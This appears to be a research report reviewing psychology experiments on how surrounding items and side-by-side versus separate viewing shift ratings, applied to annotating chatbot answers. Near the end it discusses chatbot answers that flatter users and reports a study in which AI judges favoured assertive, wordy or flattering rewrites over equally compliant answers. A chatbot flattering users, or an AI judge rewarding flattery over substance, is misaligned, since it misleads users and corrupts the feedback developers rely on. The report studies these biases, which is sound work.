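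The same person can also rate a lower salary as more satisfying than a higher one, depending on what colleagues earn. In *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025) showed each participant several distributions of colleagues' pay. These reversals sometimes occurred, and an extended range-frequency model correctly predicted when. In that model, a salary's rating is a compromise between its standing among the salaries in the current trial and its standing across trials.

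Participants who imagined having the lowest salary in a firm were less satisfied the more its best-paid employee earned, which didn't fit the original model. The researchers concluded that people were also responding to how underpaid they were compared with others. A revised model that included this inequity described both the satisfaction ratings and how likely people said they were to accept a job offer.

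Salary ratings are an imperfect guide to chatbot ratings, because the two may fall for different reasons. Learning that a colleague earns $70,000 may make someone less happy with $46,000, so a lower rating may accurately report a changed opinion. An annotator who gives an answer a lower rating after reading a brilliant one may think just as well of it as she would have otherwise, and only be reserving her 7s for better answers.

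### Whether context changes the impression or the answer

Surrounding items could change an item's scale value, or only how the judge converts that value into a number. Ratings of single items cannot show which changed, because every rating depends on both. Mellers and Birnbaum separated the two effects by having people judge pairs.

They began with ratings. In one experiment, 883 students judged the darkness of small squares filled with irregular dots. Everyone saw six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots. Each student also saw five more patterns, which were either light, with 14 to 23 dots, or dark, with 47 to 77. (All eleven patterns were on one sheet, so in this report's terms the students scored items in joint evaluation. Parducci had found similar effects when people saw items one after another.)

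The six shared patterns had the same range on both sheets, but students whose sheet had mostly light patterns gave higher ratings to the shared patterns in the middle of that range. Parducci had found that such effects tend to shrink when a scale has more points, but in this experiment the effect was still large on a 100-point scale.

Other students rated darkness with no fixed upper limit, judging each pattern as a multiple of a standard pattern that counted as 100. The surrounding patterns affected these numbers in much the same way. Students also gave much higher numbers when the largest example in the instructions was 900 than when it was 300. The results included a reversal like the one between the two annotators. Students who saw mostly light patterns gave the 27-dot pattern a higher number than students who saw mostly dark patterns gave the 40-dot pattern, although every group rated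 the 40-dot pattern as the darker of the two.

In the next experiment, Mellers and Birnbaum gave 80 new students the same sheets but asked them to compare pairs of patterns. Some judged how much darker one pattern was than the other, and others judged how many times as dark it was. Mellers and Birnbaum wanted to find out whether the gaps between patterns changed with the context.

Among mostly light patterns, the ratings of 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those of 60 and 90. Among mostly dark patterns, the ratings of 60 and 90 were further apart. If the context had changed how dark the patterns looked, students with the light sheet should have judged the step from 12 to 18 dots to be larger than the step from 60 to 90, and students with the dark sheet should have judged it to be smaller. But the order of the gaps was largely the same on both sheets, and the scale values estimated from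 the two groups were almost identical. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the context had changed only the conversion of perceived darkness into ratings.

Asking only which pattern was darker would not have distinguished the two accounts, because 90 dots look darker than 60 on both. The context could stretch or squeeze the scale values without changing their order, but this would change the gaps between them, and in Thurstone's model those gaps determine how often the better item wins. Since the judged gaps did not change with context, the win rates for such simple items probably wouldn't depend much on the surrounding items either.

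The result is similar for numerals. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) report that scale values estimated from judgements of pairs agreed closely with those that had been derived from ratings using range-frequency theory.

Surrounding items may also affect a rating through memory. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports that the values people recalled depended on how densely other values were packed around them. An annotator who compares a response with one she read yesterday may therefore be relying on a distorted memory of the earlier one, even if context didn't change her first impression of it.

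### When the judge has to weigh different qualities

Darkness is a single quality, while annotators usually have to weigh several. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, came closer to that task by asking 160 students to rate the performance of imaginary classmates, most of them on the basis of two exam scores. The same forty pairs of scores appeared in two classes, one where most students had low totals and one where most had high totals.

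Raters gave the shared pairs of scores higher ratings in the weaker class, but the estimated scale values of the exam scores were again nearly identical in the two classes. The results fitted a simple account in which raters added the two scores and then judged the total against the other totals in the class. Mellers and Birnbaum gave some raters a chart of the scores on one exam, thinking it might encourage them to judge each score against its own distribution before adding, but it made little difference.

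The two exams were equally long, and the instructions described them as comparable, so raters could add the scores directly. In the last of the 1982 experiments, the two things being judged had no common unit. Mellers and Birnbaum showed 157 students circles next to dot patterns. For each pair, the students judged how much the circle's size exceeded the dots' darkness, or the reverse, and also rated the pair's "total intensity". All the students saw the same six circles, but each of four groups saw a different set of dot patterns.

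This time the scale values changed. A pattern with 27 dots had a higher scale value when most of the other patterns were lighter than when most were darker. The gap in scale value between 12 and 90 dots was also smaller when the set ran from 6 to 180 dots. Range-frequency theory predicts the direction of these shifts, although the rank effect was weaker than expected. The shifts appeared in both tasks, so they were not specific to judging differences.

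Mellers and Birnbaum's explanation is that people can't subtract darkness from size directly, so they first work out where each item stands among others of its own kind and then compare the standings. Another study by Mellers found the same pattern for fairness in academic pay. People thought a professor's salary was fair when it stood as high among the salaries as the professor's merit did among the merit ratings.

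If annotators treat friendliness and completeness this way, their comparisons will depend on the rest of the queue. For example, an annotator might choose between a curt answer with a completeness of 100 and a friendly answer with a completeness of 50. Suppose friendliness contributes 0.4 to the curt answer and 0.9 to the friendly one, and completeness contributes its *J* from the two queues used earlier.

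| Completeness of other responses | Curt, complete answer | Friendly, half-complete answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low | 0.4 + 1.00 = 1.40 | 0.9 + 0.65 = 1.55 | Friendly |
| Mostly high | 0.4 + 1.00 = 1.40 | 0.9 + 0.35 = 1.25 | Curt |

The annotator sees the same two answers side by side in both cases. Her choice flips because a half-complete answer ranks higher among less complete answers than among thorough ones. The apartments' ranking could have reversed for a similar reason when only the range of the alternatives changed. But the range can also make a quality easier to judge, and the other item in a pair can act as an anchor, so neither kind of reversal proves this mechanism.

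A large experiment on gambles counts against a general effect of this kind. In *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin analysed the choices of 728 people recruited through an online job site. Each made 60 choices between options that offered a sum of money with some probability. The sums were mostly low for half the groups and mostly high for the rest, within nearly the same range. Everyone then faced the same six choices. If people judge a sum by its rank among sums they have recently seen, the earlier choices should have affected how they weighed money against probability.

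The sums people had seen earlier did not change which option they chose or how strongly they preferred it. People who had seen mostly low sums chose the riskier option 45.2% of the time, and people who had seen mostly high sums chose it 44.2% of the time. The evidence favoured no effect on choice by about 12 to 1. Forsgren and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which rank did appear to affect ratings of single gambles, but note that other researchers have explained similar results as changes in how people use the scale. That explanation would fit the darkness experiments, where context changed the ratings but not the comparisons.

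The gamble experiment held the range almost constant, so it tested only rank. It also used money, which people can value without looking at other sums, and the six test choices may have replaced the earlier sums in people's memories. Completeness and friendliness have no familiar units, so in that respect they are more like darkness and size than money. The surrounding responses could therefore still affect annotators' comparisons, but none of these experiments asked people to judge text.

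## Why side-by-side viewing changes the weight of each quality

An annotator who reads one answer about mortgages can tell at once whether it is friendly, but she may need a second answer to notice that the first leaves out a fee. Seeing both probably doesn't much change how friendly she finds them, but it makes completeness count for more in her judgement.

Hsee and colleagues think that shifts of this kind explain why people often order the same items differently in joint and separate evaluation, an explanation they call the evaluability hypothesis. Range-frequency theory describes how people judge a value against others they know of, while the evaluability hypothesis also covers people who know of no others.

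### A weighted sum whose weights change

Evaluability is how easily a judge can tell whether a value of some quality is good or bad without anything to compare it to. In Hsee's dictionary experiment, everybody could see that a torn cover was a defect, but few students would have known whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more, on average, if it was the one that looked new, while students who saw both offered more for the torn one, which had 20,000 entries.

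According to the hypothesis, a person who sees only one dictionary doesn't know how to judge the number of entries, so 10,000 and 20,000 leave much the same impression. The state of the cover then accounts for most of the difference in price. A person who sees both dictionaries notices that one has twice as many entries and takes this into account when pricing them. The comparison adds less weight to the cover, because people could already judge its condition. If the number of entries gains enough weight, the order of the prices reverses.

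The same idea can be written as a weighted sum:

impression = *w*_hard × (value on the hard quality) + *w*_easy × (value on the easy quality).

Here "hard" and "easy" mean hard and easy to judge alone. Only the ratio of the weights, *W* = *w*_hard / *w*_easy, affects the order of two items. Suppose that A is ahead of B by *H* on the hard quality and B is ahead of A by *E* on the easy one. A comes out on top when *W* is greater than *E*/*H*. The hypothesis is that *W* is larger when people see the items together, so the order reverses when

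*W*_alone < *E*/*H* < *W*_together.

For example, response A might be 4 points more complete than response B, while B is 3 points friendlier, which makes *E*/*H* 0.75. If the annotator gives the two qualities equal weight when she sees both responses, A wins by 4 to 3. If she gives completeness half the weight of friendliness when she sees one response at a time, B wins by 3 to 2. If B were only 1 point friendlier, A would win in both formats. A change of weights can therefore affect every judgement without changing most rankings.

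### What people need to know to judge a value alone

Hsee and colleagues tested the first part of the explanation without any side-by-side viewing. They asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10. The students learned her score on an exam they had never heard of, and that a higher score was better. Each student saw only one of four scores. Some had no further information, some also knew that the average score was 1,250, and some knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. These were the average ratings:

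| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no further information, 300 extra points on the exam raised their rating by only 0.71, and the differences between their ratings of the four scores were not statistically significant. Students who knew the average score rated the scores above it differently from those below it but made little distinction within either group. Students who knew the two ends of the score range gave significantly different ratings to all four scores, and the same 300 points raised their rating by 5.26.

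In the last row, the rating rises by 2.54 between 1,200 and 1,300 but by less than 2 in every other step. Hsee and colleagues suggest that students treated the middle of the range as a dividing line between good and bad. The effect of an extra 100 points depends on where in the range they fall, so a single weight for the quality is only an approximation.

The exam was equally important in all three conditions, so how hard a quality is to judge depends on what the judge knows about it, not on its importance or on whether she understands the unit. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows exactly what $50 is worth but can't tell whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Qualities with only two possible values, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy to judge because everyone knows what the alternative is. *General Evaluability Theory*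 extends the hypothesis beyond preference reversals. In this theory, evaluability depends on the viewing mode, the judge's knowledge, and whether people's sense of the quality is inborn or learned (summarised in Lu and Hsee, 2018, *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*).

People can neglect even a very important quality when they judge one option at a time. In a 1992 survey cited by Hsee and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. In another study, people were much more sensitive to scale when each person evaluated goods of several sizes.

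Seeing one other answer gives an annotator less information than seeing a range of answers does. The annotator can tell which of the two is more complete, but not whether either is complete enough or whether the gap between them matters, and so may exaggerate small gaps.

### Experiments with conflicting qualities

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) first demonstrated a reversal between the two viewing modes in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. When people saw both settlements, 75% found the larger, unequal payment more acceptable, but 71% rated the equal one higher when they rated settlements one at a time.

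Hsee and colleagues argue that people who see one settlement don't know whether $500 or $600 is a good result, but can see immediately whether the neighbour gets more. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because people picked the more acceptable settlement in one condition and used a rating scale in the other, and this difference could have caused some of the reversal.

Hsee removed that problem in an experiment with two job candidates by asking for salaries throughout. He asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, at a salary of $20,000 to $40,000. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The students offered these salaries:

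| Viewing mode | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw only one candidate also rated how well they could judge each quality, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. These ratings measure evaluability separately from the reversal it is meant to explain. Most of the change in salaries came from the more experienced candidate, whose average offer was $6,400 higher when students saw both candidates. The other candidate's average offer was $1,500 lower. Apparently, the comparison made 70 programs look impressive without making 10 look much worse.

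In two further experiments, Hsee kept the items the same and changed only what people knew about them. One used two televisions rated for "clarity" and "warranty". The first scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty; the second scored 40 and 18. At first the 98 students knew only that higher numbers were better, and the first television attracted higher offers whether they saw both televisions or only one. Hsee then made the warranty rating easier to judge by explaining that it was the warranty's length in months, and this produced a reversal. Students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one now offered more, on average, for the television with the longer warranty.

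In the other experiment, making a quality easier to judge removed one. The items were two compact disc changers. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Half of them also learned that most changers on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered these prices:

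| What the students knew about distortion | Viewing mode | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

When people weren't told the range of distortion levels, those who saw only one changer offered $44 more if it was the 20-disc changer than if it was the one with better sound. Those who saw both offered $24 less for the 20-disc changer. When people were told the range, both groups offered more for the changer with better sound. Nearly all of this shift came from people who saw the 20-disc changer alone, who offered $79 less once they could tell that its distortion was near the bad end of the range.

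Mentioning the range increased the better-sounding changer's price lead by $89 among people who saw one changer, but by only $12 among people who saw both. If it had worked simply by drawing attention to distortion, the effect should have been similar in both groups. This result is the best evidence for the hypothesis because it ties the reversal to knowledge about one quality while the items and the response scale stay the same.

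The evidence for the reversals is weaker than the summary tables suggest. In each of Hsee's four experiments, the preference in one of the two viewing modes missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This happened for the dictionaries and televisions when people saw them alone (*p* = 0.1 and 0.12), and for the programmers and disc changers when people saw them together (*p* = 0.1 and 0.06). The difference between viewing modes was significant in all four experiments. Viewing mode clearly changed how people valued the options relative to each other, but the data are less conclusive about whether it reversed which one they preferred.

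Studies of teaching offer a case closer to chatbot answers. Students gave higher ratings to expressive lecturers who said little of substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. In 1984 the psychologist Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness without a direct comparison because they have heard many lecturers, but have no standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that comparing lectures would make their judgements reflect the content more accurately. Hsee and colleagues quote this as an early version of their own idea, though it was only a prediction.

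### When people pay more for less

Each pair so far involves a real conflict between two qualities that a sensible person could care about. In *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), one item is better in every way that ought to matter, yet people who see the items separately value it less.

In one experiment, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and another overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces. A second experiment replaced the measurements with life-size drawings and filled the larger cup exactly to the top. In a third, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces, and the larger had those plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones.

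| Items | Viewing mode | Price of the larger amount | Price of the smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with measurements | Alone | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Ice cream, with measurements | Together | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings | Alone | $1.80 | $2.23 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings | Together | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | Alone | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Dinnerware | Together | $32.03 | $29.70 |

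All these differences were statistically significant. Hsee's explanation is that when people can't judge an amount, they rely on a second quality, which is how the amount compares with whatever standard is at hand. Few people know whether 7 ounces is a generous serving, so they go by whether the cup is overflowing. The number of intact plates and cups in a set is also hard to judge, but people can easily see that broken pieces make the set flawed. When people see both items, they use each as the standard for the other.

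The explanation also implies limits to the effect. Hsee expects people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth, to be less likely to make this mistake. The effect should be unlikely if both cups overflow. He points out that nobody in these experiments knowingly preferred less, because the people who paid more for the smaller amount did not know a larger one existed.

A similar effect could occur with chatbot answers. One answer might make four correct points, while another makes the same four, three more correct ones and a garbled one. An annotator who sees only the longer answer will notice the garbled point but may not appreciate the three extra ones. The comparison with dinnerware is imperfect, because a buyer can throw away a broken saucer but a false statement may mislead the reader, so a lower rating for the longer answer could be reasonable.

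The standard can also be the category an item belongs to. In another experiment in the same paper, 83 students imagined receiving a farewell gift from a friend. For some, the gift was a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50. For others, it was a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, the scarf group rated the friend's generosity at 5.63 and the coat group rated it at 5.00. Birnbaum gave a similar explanation for why the number 9 got higher ratings than 221.

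Categories could also explain reversals between items that have little in common. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of two public problems, a cancer that affects elderly people and cyanide fishing around coral reefs in Asia. The fishing seemed more important when each person saw only one problem, but the cancer seemed more important when people saw both. The suggested reason is that people who consider the cancer alone compare it with other diseases, among which it seems minor, while people who consider the fishing alone compare it with other environmental problems, among which it seems serious.

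### Replications

These findings have replicated unevenly. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the gift experiment with 7,646 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychological findings around the world. Participants rated the friend's generosity at 5.50 on average when the gift was the scarf and 4.61 when it was the coat. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.69 in the original. Only 15 of the 28 replications produced a significant effect in the original direction, so this was one of the more durable results. But nobody in the gift experiment saw both gifts, so it doesn't test the effect of comparison.

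Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better*, repeated the gift, ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 people and tested both viewing modes for the ice cream and dinnerware. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations. (The replication's figures for joint evaluation use the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two items, so they are not directly comparable with the other figures.)

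| Experiment | Viewing mode | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Alone | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream | Alone | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware | Alone | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ice cream | Together | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | Together | 0.37 | 0.09 |

People who saw only one item again valued the smaller amount more in every experiment. The opposite preference among people who saw both was weaker than expected, and for the dinnerware it could have been zero. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference talk about the replication, points out that, oddly, the surprising preference for the smaller amount held up better than the obvious preference for the larger one, and suggests that the supposed mechanism may be wrong.

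The viewing format still seems to have made a large difference. People clearly favored the smaller dinnerware set when they saw only one of the two, but priced the sets about equally when they saw both. But the result does weaken the claim that comparison makes the hard-to-evaluate quality decisive. People who saw both sets could count the extra cups, yet on average they offered little more for the larger set. Perhaps they didn't want more cups, or perhaps the broken saucers still put them off.

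### Reversals between choosing, pricing and matching

Most earlier research on preference reversals concerned the response scale. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), people chose one bet from each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a higher chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. A pair might offer a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $100. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

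Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed this to the way people work out a price. They start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features, so the prize dominates the answer. A choice has no such starting point. Later psychologists generalised the idea into a compatibility principle, which holds that a quality counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports that the reversal seen in laboratory students also occurred among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who used different strategies for choosing bets and pricing them.

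In the 1971 experiments, however, people saw two bets when they chose and one when they named a price. Schmeltzer and colleagues found that the classic reversal disappeared when people saw the bets the same way in both tasks. Whether they chose or named a price, people preferred high-variance bets when they saw them alone and low-variance bets when they saw them in pairs.

Schmeltzer and colleagues count this as support for the evaluability hypothesis. High-variance gambles typically combine large prizes with long odds, so the hypothesis can explain why people like them more when they see them alone only if the prize is easier to judge alone than the chance of winning. Hsee and colleagues, discussing other experiments with gambles, see no reason to think that a probability is especially hard to judge alone. The result is therefore better evidence that viewing mode matters for gambles than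 that evaluability is the reason.

Birnbaum (1992) discusses a related finding by Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce that the classic preference reversals shrank when they inferred prices from people's choices instead of asking people to state them. A researcher can infer a price by offering a gamble against various sums of money and seeing where the person switches. This method puts a second option in view and also turns pricing into choosing, so either change could explain the result.

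Viewing mode cannot explain every reversal, because some occur while both items are in view throughout. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found one in 1988 by comparing choice with a task called matching. In an example that Hsee and colleagues retell, two engineers are applying for a job. Candidate A has a technical score of 86 and a human relations score of 76, while candidate B has 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked A. Other people saw the same scores with one missing and filled it in to make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied a preference for B. For example, someone who thinks B would need a technical score of 75 to equal A must consider the actual B, with 78, better than A.

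Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained this by the prominence principle, according to which people give the most important quality more weight when choosing than when matching. Technical skill presumably mattered most for an engineer, so people gave it more weight when they had to choose. The principle doesn't explain the result for the disc changers, because learning the usual range of distortion shouldn't have changed which quality was more important.

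Ratings and choices can also disagree even when people see all the items together in both tasks. Nowlis and Simonson showed people several products at once and asked some to choose one and others to rate how likely they were to buy each. People who chose tended to favour cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated tended to favour better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 didn't reduce the reversal. Hsee and colleagues reply that shoppers already knew roughly what microwaves cost, so the range added little.

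In *Attribute task compatibility*, Nowlis and Simonson give an explanation that overlaps with the evaluability hypothesis. Qualities that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, weigh more when people compare options. Qualities that are harder to compare but mean more on their own, such as a brand name, weigh more when people evaluate options separately. A price can be easy both to compare and to judge alone, so the two explanations don't always make the same prediction. If Nowlis and Simonson are right, comparing responses could lead annotators to give extra weight to whatever they can compare precisely, such as the number of steps in a set of instructions, even if they could judge it well enough in a single response.

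Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) found in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* that people ordered gambles differently depending on whether they rated the gambles' attractiveness, rated their risk, named buying or selling prices, or judged how strongly they preferred one gamble to another. So even if annotators always see both responses on the screen, asking them to click on the better one instead of scoring each one could change some preferences.

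### Curved values and preferences that people can defend

Other mechanisms could produce the reversals between viewing modes. In one that Hsee describes, people who see two items evaluate the difference between them, whereas people who see one evaluate its full amount. This changes the weight of a payment if each extra dollar feels less valuable than the one before. Suppose that the felt value of money is its square root. If the neighbour evaluates each settlement alone, the felt values of the two payments differ by √600 − √500, or about 2.1. If she sees both and thinks directly about the extra $100, its felt value is √100, or 10. Her own payment therefore gains weight in joint evaluation even if she knows exactly how good $500 is.

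Bazerman and two co-authors later proposed a different reason for the result with the neighbours. They distinguish what people want to do from what they think they should do, and argue that people follow their wants more freely when they see only one option. On this account, people want to refuse an unfair settlement but think they should take the larger payment. Hsee and colleagues find this plausible for disputes over money and fairness, but object that it is often hard to know in advance which quality is the "want" and which the "should", for example with grades and programming experience. The account also doesn't explain why a reversal disappeared when people had information about distortion.

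Li and Hsee (2019) combine the two ideas in *Beyond preference reversal*. They first point out a weakness in most of the earlier experiments. When two items differ on two qualities, a reversal shows that one quality has gained weight relative to the other, which is a change in *W* in the weighted sum. It doesn't show whether the hard quality counts for more in joint evaluation, the easy one counts for less, or both.

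They therefore used items that differed on only one quality and measured how much it affected judgements in each viewing mode. They expected the effect to depend on the quality's evaluability and its justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base their decision on it. Having written 200 programs rather than 100 is a good reason to prefer a job candidate, but either number is hard to judge alone, so the difference should have a larger effect in joint evaluation. It is easy to tell whether a candidate belongs to a minority that suffers discrimination, but this is a bad basis for the decision, so it should have a larger effect in separate evaluation.

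Four experiments supported both predictions, including one in a natural setting and one that varied evaluability and justifiability independently. The finding about bad reasons is important because evaluability alone doesn't explain why an easily judged quality would lose influence when people see two items. A plausible explanation is that a person who sees two candidates with the same qualifications can't prefer one without noticing why.

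Flattery in a chatbot's answer might be a similar case. It is easy to notice, but many annotators would be reluctant to give it as their reason for choosing an answer. If so, comparing two answers would reduce the effect of flattery, but only if annotators recognise it as a reason for their preference. An annotator who thinks she prefers the flattering answer because it is "more helpful" would see no need to correct her judgement.

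### How general the effect is

Lu and Hsee report that preferences reverse between side-by-side and separate viewing in hiring, consumer choice, moral judgement and healthcare decisions. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, adds politics and law, and says it is unresolved which way of viewing is more reliable. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of imaginary elections in which people who saw two candidates voted for the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a conviction for a minor offence. People who saw only one candidate gave higher ratings to the candidate who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record.

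These examples show that the effect occurs in many settings, but not how often. Researchers designed most of the pairs to set a quality that is hard to judge alone against one that is easy. The 1999 review collected pairs in which the preference had reversed, so it can't show how often preferences reverse in ordinary pairs.

The weighted sum gives some idea of how much this selection could matter. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that completeness has the same weight as friendliness in joint evaluation and half the weight in separate evaluation. Suppose also that the gaps between two responses on the two qualities are independent, with all sizes up to some maximum equally likely. In half of all pairs, one response is then better on both qualities and wins in either format. In the other half, the formats favour different responses when *E*/*H* is between 0.5 and 1, which happens a quarter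 of the time. The two formats would therefore disagree about one pair in eight, even though the change in weights applies to every pair.

The real share of pairs in which the preference reverses could be higher or lower. If careful answers tend to be both friendlier and more complete, fewer pairs will involve a conflict between those qualities, so fewer preferences will reverse. Expert annotators should also show smaller shifts, since a mortgage adviser doesn't need a second answer to notice a missing fee. But developers often compare responses from the same model, which may be similar, and when two responses are nearly tied, a small shift in weights can change which one is preferred.

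Most of Hsee's experiments also measured preferences in dollars, which may have made the effect look smaller than it would on other scales. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* argues that asking people for a price makes them think of outside standards, such as the market price of similar goods, so context affects the prices they state less than the choices they make.

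The number of items may matter too. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that adding a third option changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation. The weight annotators give each quality may also differ when a developer shows them four responses at a time instead of two.

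## Small and irrelevant differences seen side by side

When two answers are equally accurate and complete, an annotator who has to pick one must rely on some other difference, such as one answer being forty words longer or being worded more confidently. She might not have noticed this difference if she had read either answer alone, and the chatbot's user will normally see only one. Joint evaluation can give more weight to important qualities that are hard to judge in a single answer, but it can also let a trivial difference decide the choice.

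### Distinction bias

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options overestimate how much a difference in amount will matter to someone who has only one of them. On their account, a person who sees a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. Her reaction changes sharply around a reference point, such as zero, and barely changes elsewhere. A person who sees several values side by side reacts to every difference between them. Comparison should therefore exaggerate the difference between earning $60,000 and $70,000, but not the difference between an interesting job and a tedious one.

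In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four sales figures and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered a single figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures together | Happiness, one figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
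| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

In Hsee and Zhang's study of book sales, students who compared the figures rated their happiness 5.20 points higher at 240 copies than at 80. Among students who saw only one figure, the difference was 0.72 points and not statistically significant. The pattern was the opposite between no sales and 80 copies. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, the two groups gave almost the same answers, presumably because students know how good a B is without seeing an A.

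Range-frequency theory offers another possible explanation for these ratings. It predicts that people will rate four evenly spaced values at even intervals over the scale, at 1, 3.67, 6.33 and 9. The students who compared the figures came close to that, so they may have been spreading their ratings across the scale rather than mispredicting their happiness.

An experiment with real choices avoids this problem. Hsee and Zhang asked students in China to choose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, whether they were choosing for themselves or for other students who would never learn of the alternative. Yet among students who were given one of these tasks without a choice, those who wrote about a success were much happier, at 2.41 against −0.71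 on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who chose for others predicted that the larger chocolate would give 2.20 points more pleasure than the smaller one, but it gave no more.

An annotator is in much the same position as the students who chose for others, since she compares two answers on behalf of a user who will read only one. But the evidence for distinction bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. The poetry result replicated, but in the other experiment, people who compared lists of pleasant or unpleasant words did not consistently overestimate the effect of a longer list. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records no other attempt, so the chocolate experiment may not have had an independent test.

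### Adding assertiveness, wordiness and flattery

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied irrelevant differences using AI judges, which are language models that assess responses in place of human annotators. The judges were four open models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Each judge either scored one response at a time from 1 to 7 or compared two, with ties allowed. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results.

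Their first dataset had 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as using bullet points or avoiding the words "yes" and "no". A program can check such instructions, so the researchers could produce pairs of responses that followed them equally well. GPT-4 wrote a response that obeyed all three instructions, then rewrote it in an assertive, wordy or flattering style. The researchers told the judges to assess only the formatting.

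The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. They tended to choose the rewritten response, although the most effective style varied between models.

Some rewrites may have given the judges a reason to prefer them. One prompt about the Arctic asked for more than five capitalised words. Both versions complied, but the assertive one had more than twice as many as the other. A judge looking for the response that "better adheres" to the instructions could take that as a real advantage.

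The second dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six chatbots. The researchers could not check the quality of these answers automatically, so they recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They told the rewriting model to keep the factual content, including any mistakes. In one assertive rewrite, a plain statement about the number of bus passengers became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". The table shows how often the rewritten answer won, averaged over the four judges.

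| Added feature | Flips in comparisons | Flips in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Three very different styles had almost the same effect, which is odd. Judges may like all three equally, or the newer model that rewrote the answers, which came from older and often weaker chatbots, may have improved them in ways common to all three styles. Some close decisions might also flip after any change of wording. Testing a neutral paraphrase of the losing answer would show how many flips to expect without an added feature.

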